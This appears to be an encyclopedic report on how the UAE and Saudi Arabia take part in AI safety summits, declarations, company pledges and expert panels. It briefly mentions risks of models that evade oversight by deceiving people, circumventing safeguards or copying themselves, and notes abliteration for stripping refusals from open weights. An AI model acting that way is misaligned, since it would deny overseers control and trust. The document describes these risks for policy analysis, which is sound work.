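# UAE and Saudi participation in international AI safety institutions and summits

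## Summits, safety institutes and who speaks for the two states

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have put more money into artificial intelligence than the other Gulf monarchies, and both have taken part in the diplomacy over its dangers that has developed since 2023. Their representatives have signed declarations at AI summits and sat on international expert panels, and Saudi Arabia has founded a centre for AI ethics under the auspices of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. Neither state belonged to the international network of government AI safety institutes when the network last published its membership, in July 2026. These activities carry very different obligations, and some carry none, so they need to be considered separately when judging how much the two governments intend to build any real check on advanced AI.

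### Safety, ethics and security

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write, reason and program, and increasingly they carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. A model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 is ordinary now.

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, whether the harm comes from misuse, malfunction or people losing control of the system. For example, a laboratory might check whether a new model can guide an amateur through culturing a dangerous virus.

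AI ethics is a set of principles for fair, transparent and rights-respecting use of AI, and it applies to AI of any capability. For example, a simple program that ranks job applicants and marks women down raises an ethical problem, though nobody would expect it to cause a catastrophe.

Technology security is the protection of chips, models and data from theft, diversion or hostile use. The UAE, for example, agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for access to advanced US technology, including Nvidia's AI chips, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

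A state can do well at one of these and do nothing about the others. For example, a data centre might have armed guards, fully licensed chips and an entry log, and still run a model that no public body has checked for dangerous capabilities.

AI safety overlaps with security and arms control. Stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) is a security breach, but it is also a safety problem because the thief can strip out the safeguards. Weapons are harder to classify. Christou (2026) reported in *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms* that in October 2026 the minister, Omar Al Olama, called on the major powers to agree on how to regulate AI in destructive systems. His worry about severe harm belongs with safety, but his request is closer to arms control, and such an agreement would not give the UAE any means of examining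 a model.

Official and press language in the region tends to blur the line between AI safety work and commercial or infrastructure projects. *UAE, US deepen AI and technology partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026), a report by the UAE's state news agency in Gulf News, uses the phrase "responsible AI technologies" in its account of a Washington meeting about supply chains and secure infrastructure. *Saudi Arabia Doubles Down on AI Ambitions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes data centres, training schemes and company funding as showing a "dedication to the ethical and responsible deployment of AI". Building data centres is not evidence of ethical deployment, and neither text describes anyone testing a model. Readers can therefore learn little from words like "responsible" and "trusted" without knowing what a government did under those labels.

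### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and researches how to test them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments followed.

Outsiders notice the safety institutes mainly for their testing. In autumn 2024, for instance, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They measured how much it could help with biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get around its safeguards.

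Institutes spend much of their remaining effort on research into test methods, because a raw score can understate or overstate a model's ability. A model may fail a task only because the testers prompted it badly, or pass because the answers were in its training data. Institutes also exchange findings with counterparts abroad, which keeps small teams from repeating each other's work, and they advise the bodies that write technical standards.

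Most institutes cannot license a model or block its release. The British institute works through agreements with developers, who can in practice decide how much access to give and how early. The European Union is the main exception. Its AI Office helps enforce the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models and fine the companies that make them.

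Safety oversight here means a public body's ability to examine advanced models, obtain information about them and act on what it finds. A typical safety institute can examine models, but it depends on companies' cooperation for information and has to leave it to others to act on its findings. Founding an institute would not by itself give Abu Dhabi or Riyadh safety oversight, but it is hard to see how either could have oversight without people who know how to run the tests.

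Bodies that work on AI safety no longer always have "safety" in their names. In 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute, the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in December the international network dropped "safety" from its title. The British institute still does AI safety work, testing frontier models for severe risks.

### The summit series

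The AI summits bring together governments, AI companies and researchers. They are not based on a treaty and have no permanent membership, so each host largely sets the agenda for its summit.

- Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and concentrated on the risks of frontier AI.
- South Korea and Britain held the second in Seoul in May 2024, where they added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda and where leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments.
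- France called its meeting in Paris in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and gave much more room to investment and to AI in the public interest.
- India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, with economic development and wider access to AI at its centre.

Only the first summit, in 2023, had "safety" in its title, and the subject of later summits has moved away from safety. A government that endorsed both the 2023 and 2026 texts endorsed two different things. The change also made attendance easier for states mainly interested in building AI, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

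The United Nations runs a separate track, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all its members. Al Olama told the Dialogue in July 2026 that access to technology and infrastructure must have priority, according to Combs (2026), in *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*. This development argument is common among states outside the small group that builds frontier models.

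### Who acts abroad for each state

Saudi Arabia's main body is the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), which represents the kingdom in most international AI bodies. It has led national strategy on data and AI since 2019, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, and is chaired by Mohammed bin Salman, the crown prince and prime minister. The strategy has six headings: ambition, competencies, policies, investment, innovation and ecosystem. Safety could come under "policies", but it has no heading of its own. SDAIA is also responsible for growing the AI sector while speaking for the kingdom on AI risk.

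The Saudi communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, does much of the recruiting of foreign companies. In September 2026 he was in Silicon Valley offering AI firms computing capacity, capital and market access, according to Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026).

Al Olama, the Minister of State for AI, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications, is the UAE's public face on AI. He attended the UN dialogue on behalf of the president, according to Al Bayan's *نيابةً عن رئيس الدولة.. عمر سلطان العلماء يشارك في الحوار العالمي* (2026), so he speaks for the state as well as his own office. The UAE Cyber Security Council, a federal body headed by Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, sets cyber security policy and leads when the government treats AI as a cyber security issue.

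A different set of officials handles technology security with the United States. In June 2026, Saeed Al Hajeri, another minister of state, led the Emirati delegation to Washington for the Pax Silica Summit, a meeting of an American-led grouping on AI supply chains. Gulf News reported that the delegation included the assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, the telecommunications regulator and several companies, among them G42, the Abu Dhabi AI firm that leads the country's largest data centre project.

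Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Al Olama, the Emirati minister who talks about AI risk at the UN, does not control the company's computers, and his public statements do not bind it. In Saudi Arabia, the crown prince chairs SDAIA and also founded Humain, the state-backed company that is building the kingdom's AI data centres, as Fortune (2025) noted. He could in principle quickly apply SDAIA's international promises to those data centres if he chose to.

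### Why the two states matter

Neither country makes a frontier model. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute publishes the Falcon models, and Humain offers ALLaM, an Arabic-language model that SDAIA began, but these models trail the leading American systems. The two states matter because of what they fund and what they are preparing to host.

The UAE has the largest single project, an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW). The presidents of the UAE and the United States attended its unveiling in May 2025, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described it as the largest such deployment outside the US. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. At full size, the campus could draw as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage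 faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

Much less than that exists so far. The first phase is a 1 GW cluster costing $30 billion. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Arabic, reported that in September 2026 the developer, Khazna, was still planning to switch on the first 200 megawatts (MW) in the last quarter of the year. Iranian missiles and drones struck Gulf states during the war that began in February 2026, and damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, among other buildings. Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the later phases would probably become a network of centres across the country, some perhaps underground, rather than a single site. G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

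Saudi Arabia started with less data centre capacity. Its total, for AI and all other uses, rose from 68 MW in 2021 to 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, according to official figures in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). That is about 12 watts per resident, against around 50 in the UAE. Since the UAE has about a third as many people, the two countries' current totals are probably not far apart.

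MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives 480 MW for a single government data centre in Riyadh, which is more than the official total for all of Saudi Arabia. The figures probably conflict because one is design capacity and the other is capacity in use.

Saudi targets for AI capacity differ depending on who states them. Humain plans 1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. For the kingdom as a whole, *Saudi Arabia’s AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (Al-Kinani, 2026) gives 3 GW and 6.9 GW for the same years, while Arab News reported a plan for over 14 GW. In 2025 Humain said it aimed to supply 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034.

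These numbers probably overstate what will be built. Humain and Amazon announced up to 150,000 Nvidia chips for an "AI Zone" in Riyadh, but Amazon has since said it will provide up to 50 MW there by 2028, which would run only a fraction of that many chips. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, in a forecast that Hancock cites, estimated the kingdom's financing needs to 2030 by assuming that about half of the announced capacity gets built.

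According to the Saudi Gazette, Humain is working with xAI, the American company behind the Grok models, on a Saudi site of more than 500 MW meant for training and running future versions of Grok. If that happens, frontier models will be trained in Saudi Arabia. xAI's staff and expertise would still be largely American, and owning the building would not let Saudi Arabia see inside the model. But Saudi Arabia controls the land and electricity, and it could make safety testing or disclosure a condition of using them.

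Investment gives the two states a second route to influence. In July 2026 MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, raised $49 billion for AI deals. State-backed entities from the region are among the most prominent backers of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, Al-Eqtisadiah reported. An investor of that size could ask AI companies questions that a small country's regulator cannot.

### Seven ways of taking part

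The UAE and Saudi Arabia have had seven ways to take part in international AI safety efforts. A government can sign a non-binding summit declaration, and the companies it owns or backs can make a pledge about how they will develop their models. It can send experts to an international panel, where they help assess the evidence, usually in a personal capacity. It can host a centre, as Riyadh hosts the International Center for AI Research and Ethics. It can also join the network of safety institutes, test models in a domestic laboratory, or enter a security agreement that governs who may buy chips and who may have access to them. Of these, only the network and the domestic laboratory routinely examine AI models.

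## Signing summit declarations and company pledges

A government that endorses a summit declaration takes on no legal obligation. Whether a text counts as a treaty depends mainly on whether the states intended to be bound, and drafters make that clear through their choice of verbs. Summit declarations use "resolve", "affirm", "recognise" or "intend" instead of the "shall" found in treaties. Parliaments do not ratify them, and no secretariat collects reports on what the signatories do afterwards.

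Endorsement carries some political weight. Other governments can quote the text back at a signatory, and officials can cite it at home in arguments with other ministries. Negotiators also tend to base new texts on the wording of old ones, so a government that has accepted a phrase will find it awkward to object to it later. These effects are stronger when the wording is specific, and the summit texts vary a lot in how specific they are.

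### Bletchley

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the UAE and Saudi Arabia with 26 other countries and the European Union. The list is headed "The countries represented were", so a government joined by attending and agreeing to the text. New Zealand joined later, in October 2024.

The governments accepted that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through either deliberate misuse or loss of human control. They were especially concerned about the risks in cyber security and biotechnology. They set out to build a shared body of evidence about frontier AI risks and to develop policies in each country to deal with them, including tools for safety testing and "relevant public sector capability". They also resolved to support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety.

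The declaration comes closest to safety oversight in the phrase "relevant public sector capability". A state could meet this with a fully staffed safety institute or with two officials who read the research. The governments also agreed that approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so each can judge for itself whether it has done enough.

The signatories placed a particularly strong responsibility on the developers of frontier AI. For Saudi Arabia in 2023, those developers were all foreign companies. The UAE was closer to being a frontier developer then than it is now. Two months before the summit, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had released Falcon 180B, which was briefly among the strongest models that anyone could download.

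### Two groups at Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the UAE and Saudi Arabia joined the ministers' statement but not the leaders' declaration. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration, with an annex called the Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. On 22 May ministers from 27 countries, including those ten, and the EU agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains all of these texts.

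The ministers were more specific about danger than the smaller group of leaders. They described two dangers that do not appear in the leaders' declaration. One is a model that gives real help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model that evades human oversight by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission.

The leaders supported efforts to "create or expand" AI safety institutes and undertook to encourage networks between them. The annex covers making testing methods compatible, sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring safety incidents, and exchanging or jointly building evaluations. The leaders also expressed a shared ambition to develop an international network, and most of them helped found it as the Network six months later.

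The ministers made four undertakings that bear on severe risk.

- They recognised their role in establishing frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models that are on sale or publicly available in their countries.
- They recognised an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their countries, where those models could pose severe risks.
- They planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, meaning the points at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.
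- They planned to share test data and good practice, and to write testing guidelines together, through their "AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions".

The undertaking on external evaluation has become more relevant to Saudi Arabia since 2024. If xAI trains Grok at a Humain site, the Saudi government will already have recognised a role in having outsiders test it. The wording is weak, since a state can promote evaluations without requiring any. xAI could also argue that it develops Grok in the United States and only rents machines in Saudi Arabia.

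The phrase "other relevant institutions" allowed states without a safety institute to take part. Saudi Arabia's SDAIA might qualify, as might an Emirati ministry. The ministers also agreed that test methods should account for different languages and cultures, which is an obvious opportunity for the two Gulf states. Both fund Arabic-language models, and safeguards that work in English often fail in languages a developer has tested less.

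Ministers had hoped to prepare the thresholds for the Paris summit, but it ended without governments agreeing on any. This is probably the clearest example in the summit series of a non-binding undertaking going unfulfilled after a host with different priorities took over.

The organisers seem to have reused a group of countries from the previous summit that included no Gulf state, so the two states' absence from the leaders' text does not look like a refusal. The same ten countries (the G7, Australia, South Korea and Singapore) and the EU had met AI companies on the second day of the Bletchley summit to discuss testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

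An invitation might have caused difficulties anyway, because the leaders called for cooperation on AI to "protect and promote democratic values", a phrase that an absolute monarchy cannot easily endorse. The ministers' wider text mentioned human rights and fundamental freedoms but not democratic values, possibly so that countries like Saudi Arabia could sign.

Countries could still decline to sign the ministers' text. China attended the summit and took part in the discussions on safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but did not sign. Brazil and Ireland, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign either. The UAE and Saudi Arabia signed both texts, although the second had more detailed language on severe risk, and that counts slightly in their favour.

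### Paris and New Delhi

Fifty-eight countries signed the closing statement of the AI Action Summit in February 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The UAE was one of them, but Saudi Arabia was not on the list issued at the summit.

The signatories named three guiding principles, which Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* reproduces: science, solutions (with an emphasis on open AI models) and policy standards. Their priorities included narrowing digital divides and pursuing the UN's development goals. They said little about severe risk beyond praising the two earlier summits and noting the voluntary commitments companies had made in Seoul. Signing gave governments no new duty to deal with dangerous models.

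The United States and Britain declined to sign. The British government complained, among other things, that the text did not deal adequately with national security. Saudi Arabia's absence from the signatories is therefore very weak evidence of its attitude to safety. The Saudi government may have objected to something in the text, followed the United States, or failed to approve the text in time.

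The Emirati signature is also hard to interpret, because Abu Dhabi had commercial reasons to please the host. A few days before the summit, the UAE and France agreed on a 1 GW AI campus in France, with planned Emirati investment of €30 billion to €50 billion.

The New Delhi declaration, from India's summit in February 2026, had the widest support so far. It was endorsed by 88 countries and international organisations, this time including the United States and Britain. The UAE and Saudi Arabia sent delegations and very probably endorsed it too, since the endorsers include nearly every government with large AI ambitions.

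The New Delhi signatories focused mainly on access to AI resources, skills, energy efficiency, scientific research and economic growth. On trust, they favoured voluntary, industry-led measures and took note of the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks. The declaration has no passages comparable to those on weapons and loss of control in the Seoul ministers' statement. It fitted the development argument that Al Olama later made at the UN, so endorsing it would have required no concession from Abu Dhabi.

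### The Paris texts of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, France returned to the subject of severe risk in a new text issued outside the summit series. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published it with its signatories as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

Governments and companies signed the document together, and their commitments went further than those in any of the summit texts. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering loss of control and misuse in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. They also supported early warning systems for serious incidents, and the governments agreed to give whistleblowers confidential channels.

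The companies promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to build in ways to shut down models under their control, even during training. Like the summit texts, the pledge has no enforcement mechanism. The French AI safety group CeSIA said it lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

Nine governments signed: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The UAE and Saudi Arabia did not, and neither G42, the Technology Innovation Institute nor Humain was among the nine companies. Most of the world's governments did not sign either, so absence alone is weak evidence. But Bahrain's signature shows that a Gulf monarchy could sign a text of this kind, including its references to loss of control and to oversight by national authorities.

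The UAE did back a text in Paris the next day. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) counted the country among dozens of signatories and described the message to the Paris Peace Forum, an annual diplomatic conference, as a warning that children must never be exposed to untested AI models. The UAE may have committed to much less than testing models before release, because two different texts about children came out of the forum.

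Noura Al Kaabi, the minister of state who led the Emirati delegation to the Paris Peace Forum, affirmed the UAE's support for the Children First Declaration, according to Al Bayan's *نيابة عن رئيس الدولة.. نورة الكعبي تشارك في منتدى باريس للسلام 2026* (2026). The Paris Peace Forum's *Children First Declaration* (2026) is mostly about child health, nutrition, education and protection. It lists unsafe digital environments as one source of harm alongside disease, abuse and displacement.

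The other was a charter on safer AI for children. The Élysée's *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus* (2026) has sections on common principles and independent research, and annexes on a research programme and evaluation methods. OpenAI signed the charter and committed $2 million to the research, according to its *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. The research teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative results.

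Al Kaabi's remarks suggest that the UAE signed the Children First Declaration, a child welfare pledge with a digital element. If the UAE also joined the charter, it has backed a real measurement programme. Saudi Arabia's position on both texts is unclear.

Even the charter would be only loosely related to AI safety in the sense of preventing severe harm. The coalition of states associated with the charter is concerned about emotional dependence, exposure to inappropriate content and effects on children's cognitive development, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection*. These problems are serious, but an ordinary chatbot can cause them, and a government could solve them all without being able to tell whether a frontier model would help someone make a pathogen.

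A week after the Paris meetings, the UAE also signed the San Francisco Declaration on safeguarding sensitive AI technology, which concerns technology security. Saudi Arabia is not among the signatories named in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026).

The table covers the summit texts and the November texts from Paris.

| Text | Main undertaking on severe risk | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
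|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Build shared evidence and national policies on frontier AI risk | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, 21 May 2024 | Support safety institutes and link their work | No | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | Work on risk thresholds; promote external evaluations | Yes | Yes |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | None that was new | Yes | Not on the list issued at the summit |
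| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | None; voluntary measures on trust | Very probably | Very probably |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Common evaluations, published results, incident warnings | No | No |
| Children First Declaration, 10 November 2026 | None; child welfare | Supported | Unclear |

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have been most willing to sign broad texts with many signatories. This may be because they want to be included in international discussions, or because they were not invited to the smaller meetings.

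Hosting a summit would give either state a larger role. Switzerland is due to host the next one, in Geneva in 2027, and the UAE is reportedly in line to follow in 2028. An Emirati summit would be a much better test of Abu Dhabi's interest in severe risk than its signatures have been, because the organisers could choose between resuming the unfinished work on risk thresholds and holding what is mainly a trade event that also issues a declaration.

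### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

A state that endorses a declaration speaks for a whole country, usually in general terms. A company pledge covers how one developer will treat its own models, which gives outsiders something specific to check. The best-known pledges are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit. Two of the companies, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, came from Abu Dhabi. Only the United States had more companies than the UAE, and South Korea also had two.

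The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout development and use, including before release. Each would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and say what it would do if it could not. In the extreme case, it would not develop or release the model at all. Companies that had not yet published a safety framework were to do so before the Paris summit in February 2025.

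Each company chooses its own thresholds, and no body checks whether it keeps to them. A company could set its thresholds so high that it would run no real risk of breaking its pledge. But publishing the thresholds exposes them to criticism, and a written threshold is easier to criticise than a government's resolve to cooperate.

G42 met the deadline, publishing its framework in February 2025. In it, the company commits to monitoring its models for the ability to help someone create a biological threat or carry out cyber attacks. The framework describes its thresholds mainly in words, and a model crosses one when its abilities could make such an attack materially easier.

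When a model crosses a threshold, G42 applies two kinds of safeguards. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get out of the model, for example by filtering dangerous requests, and security safeguards protect its weights from theft. G42 grades each kind on a four-level scale, with stricter measures for more dangerous models. The company will restrict a model's release if it cannot reach the required level of deployment safeguards, and will pause further development if it cannot reach the required level of security. This commitment to pause is more specific than those of several better-known developers.

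G42 also presumes that one of its models is below the threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another developer's model that evaluators have found to be clearly below the threshold. This shortcut is sensible for a company that trails the leaders, because detailed biology tests are expensive and a weaker model is unlikely to be the first to cross a threshold.

The shortcut has two weaknesses. A model with a low average benchmark score may still have had extra training in a dangerous subject, and the shortcut needs a reference model that everyone agrees is harmless. During 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI began releasing their strongest models with extra biological safeguards because they could no longer rule out serious misuse. G42 can therefore compare its models only with older or weaker ones, and it will have to do more of the testing itself as its own systems improve.

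The Technology Innovation Institute signed the same commitments but appears not to have published a framework. At the end of 2025, the American evaluator METR counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, and the institute was not among them. The institute might argue that the commitments do not apply to its Falcon models because they are no longer at the frontier. That would be a fair reading of the commitments, but the institute could have made the same argument when it signed them in May 2024.

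Saudi Arabia founded Humain in May 2025, after the 2024 Seoul summit, and the company does not seem to have made a pledge equivalent to those companies made there. If xAI trains Grok on Humain's site, the model would still fall under the Seoul pledge that xAI signed in 2024, but that is an American company's pledge, with thresholds set in the United States.

In July 2026, G42 also joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia started. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said, "Frontier open models are essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). An open model is one whose weights anyone can download. Joining such an alliance expresses a view on how companies should distribute AI, but it does not replace a safety framework.

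Open models make a framework like G42's harder to apply. A company that hosts a model itself can add a filter or withdraw the model after discovering a problem, but it can't do this for copies people have already downloaded. Users can also remove the safeguards through abliteration, which edits the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. The signatories of the Paris Call acknowledged this risk while also defending the benefits of open models. G42 has to do any important testing before it publishes a model, and this applies even more to the Technology Innovation Institute, which built its reputation on open releases.

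### Pledges by companies that a state controls

People usually hope that outsiders will hold a company to its pledges. In the United States, for example, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, and journalists, investors and former employees can also put pressure on the company. Such outside pressure is weaker in Abu Dhabi. The Technology Innovation Institute is part of a government research council, and the national security adviser controls G42, so a regulator who accused either of breaking a promise would be accusing far more senior people.

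Under the Seoul commitments, companies are also supposed to set their thresholds with input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate. A government is meant to represent the public against the developer's commercial interest, but one that owns the developer gains from the model's release.

A state owner can stop a project more easily than a board that answers to impatient shareholders. Sheikh Tahnoun could stop a G42 model he considered too dangerous without a new law or a court order. G42's foreign partners can also apply some pressure. Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024 and took a seat on its board, would be embarrassed if a G42 model breached a published framework.

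G42's pledge therefore does add something to the UAE's signature at Bletchley and Seoul. UAE officials accepted in general terms that governments should manage frontier risks, while G42 specified two dangers, a way to test for them and a point at which it would stop. Anyone can now ask the company for its test results, but because of the state's ownership, the government that would normally insist on an answer is not independent of the company.

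The pledge also covers only part of G42's business. The Seoul commitments apply to models that a company develops or deploys, and on a natural reading they do not cover renting chips to another developer. OpenAI's models at the Abu Dhabi campus would come under OpenAI's framework, and G42 has not promised to check them.

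## Taking part in expert bodies

A state takes part in an expert body by nominating people to assess evidence about AI or by joining a forum where officials and specialists discuss policy. Neither creates a duty to regulate. The state supplies some of a competent person's time and sometimes pays a small fee. In return, its officials may see drafts early, meet specialists and gain limited influence over what other governments read.

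### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The International AI Safety Report surveys research on the capabilities of general-purpose AI, the harm it could cause and possible ways to reduce that harm. The governments at Bletchley agreed to support it, and Britain commissioned the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

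Bengio has the final say over the scope, writers and wording, under rules set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The writers, more than 30 for the 2026 edition, come mostly from universities and research institutes. Subject specialists review the early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior researchers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and the Expert Advisory Panel, made up of government nominees. The writers decide which comments to accept. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, run the process.

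The panel has one seat for each country invited to Bletchley, plus seats for the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. It meets at least twice for each edition. Members can point out errors, suggest missing research or argue that a subject deserves more space. In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanked them for helping to shape the interim version's scope and commenting on the full draft.

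When the members cannot agree, Bengio decides. A member who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix, but no government can strike a sentence from the AI report. Governments have far more power over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change because they approve each summary for policymakers line by line. Saudi delegates have often used the approval sessions to contest wording about fossil fuels.

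### The Saudi and Emirati nominees

Saudi Arabia nominated Fahad Albalawi of SDAIA for the interim version and the 2025 and 2026 editions. He has a doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles, and has done research on AI and control systems. He also founded a start-up that develops secure AI systems, according to his OECD profile, *Fahad Ali Albalawi*.

The UAE's first nominee to the panel of the *International AI Safety Report* was Marwan Alserkal of the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, in the Prime Minister's Office (Bengio, 2025). For the 2026 edition, the UAE nominated Noora AlMalek, an associate project manager in the government's AI office, which Al Olama heads (UK government, *International AI Safety Report*, updated July 2025). The July 2025 panel list was not final, since Australia had yet to fill its seat, so the UAE may have changed its nominee before publication.

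Both Emirati nominees worked in government offices, although Abu Dhabi has many AI researchers at the Technology Innovation Institute and its specialist AI university. Several other countries also sent officials. Officials are well placed to report findings to ministers, but researchers who have run model evaluations could do more to improve the chapters on evaluations.

The UAE also had influence through the company G42, which reviewed the 2025 and 2026 editions. The industry reviewers of the 2026 edition include "HumAIn", probably the Saudi company Humain. These reviewers had no more control over the text than the panel did.

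The United States had a nominee on the panel for the 2025 edition but is not among the nominating countries named in the 2026 edition, which include Saudi Arabia and the UAE. This is a small point in the two countries' favour, since they could also have left without consequence.

### The Saudi claim to have taken part in drafting

Saudi media described the kingdom's role more grandly. Alriyadh Daily ran the headline *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the article says that the kingdom participated in "preparing" the report, through SDAIA, for the second year in a row. Asharq Al-Awsat carried the same story under the same headline.

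Commenting on drafts can fairly be called "preparing" a report, but not "drafting" it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second edition, stated that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and listed the writers separately. None of the writers or senior advisers in either full edition gave a Saudi or Emirati institution as their affiliation.

The Saudi story also misdescribed the report's contents. It said the report proposed ways to strengthen safety standards and international governance, and it listed stronger regulatory frameworks and more investment in safety research as key messages. The report made no policy recommendations, because the rules forbid them.

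The error makes a seat on an advisory panel look like a role in setting policy. A Saudi reader could reasonably conclude that the kingdom had helped write international safety rules, when one adviser had only commented on a survey of research.

However, publicizing the findings is a legitimate part of the panel's work. The UK government expects members to share and promote them in their own countries, and it published an Arabic translation of the 2025 executive summary. An accurate Saudi account would have helped publicize the findings.

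### The Global Partnership on AI

Saudi Arabia joined the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as a state, which is a firmer commitment than nominating an adviser. Fifteen founding members, including the EU, launched the partnership in 2020 to promote responsible AI. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD's work on AI, and the OECD now supplies its secretariat. Saudi Arabia and Malta joined in February 2026, bringing the membership to 46 countries and the EU, according to the OECD's summary of the ministers' meeting, *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026).

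The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists the conditions for joining. A country must

- adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence;
- show that it takes an active role in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights";
- show that it can nominate experts who know the subject;
- pay €20,000 a year.

Existing members must also agree by consensus to admit a country. Once admitted, the country sits in the plenary, which meets twice a year to approve the work programme and policy papers and to decide on new members.

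In June 2025, the OECD announced that Saudi Arabia, represented by the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), had joined its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised 2024), according to the Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). The Recommendation has five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations for governments. Under the safety principle, people should be able to override, repair or shut down AI systems that risk causing undue harm. The recommendations for governments cover research funding, a supportive AI sector, governance, skills and international cooperation, and none requires a government to examine a frontier model.

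OECD recommendations are not legally binding. The law firm DAC Beachcroft described them as political commitments that carry an expectation of best efforts. The Recommendation therefore has similar force to a summit declaration, though the OECD reports regularly on how adherents carry it out.

Another principle is respect for "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". Saudi Arabia has therefore accepted almost the same words that might have made the Seoul leaders' declaration awkward for it. The Saudi government probably minds such language less than one would expect, at least in a text that nobody enforces. The existing members seem to have applied the human rights condition loosely, since Saudi courts have imprisoned people for social media posts.

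The Saudi government presented accession partly as good for business. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026), relaying the state news agency, listed a larger role in shaping AI standards and greater appeal to foreign investors among the benefits. Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, the president of SDAIA, announced at the New Delhi summit that the kingdom was the first Arab state to join. He also said that it ranked third in the world for contributions to the OECD's database of AI policies, with more than 60, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership*. That total shows that SDAIA reports policies diligently, but it counts a strategy document the same as an enforced law.

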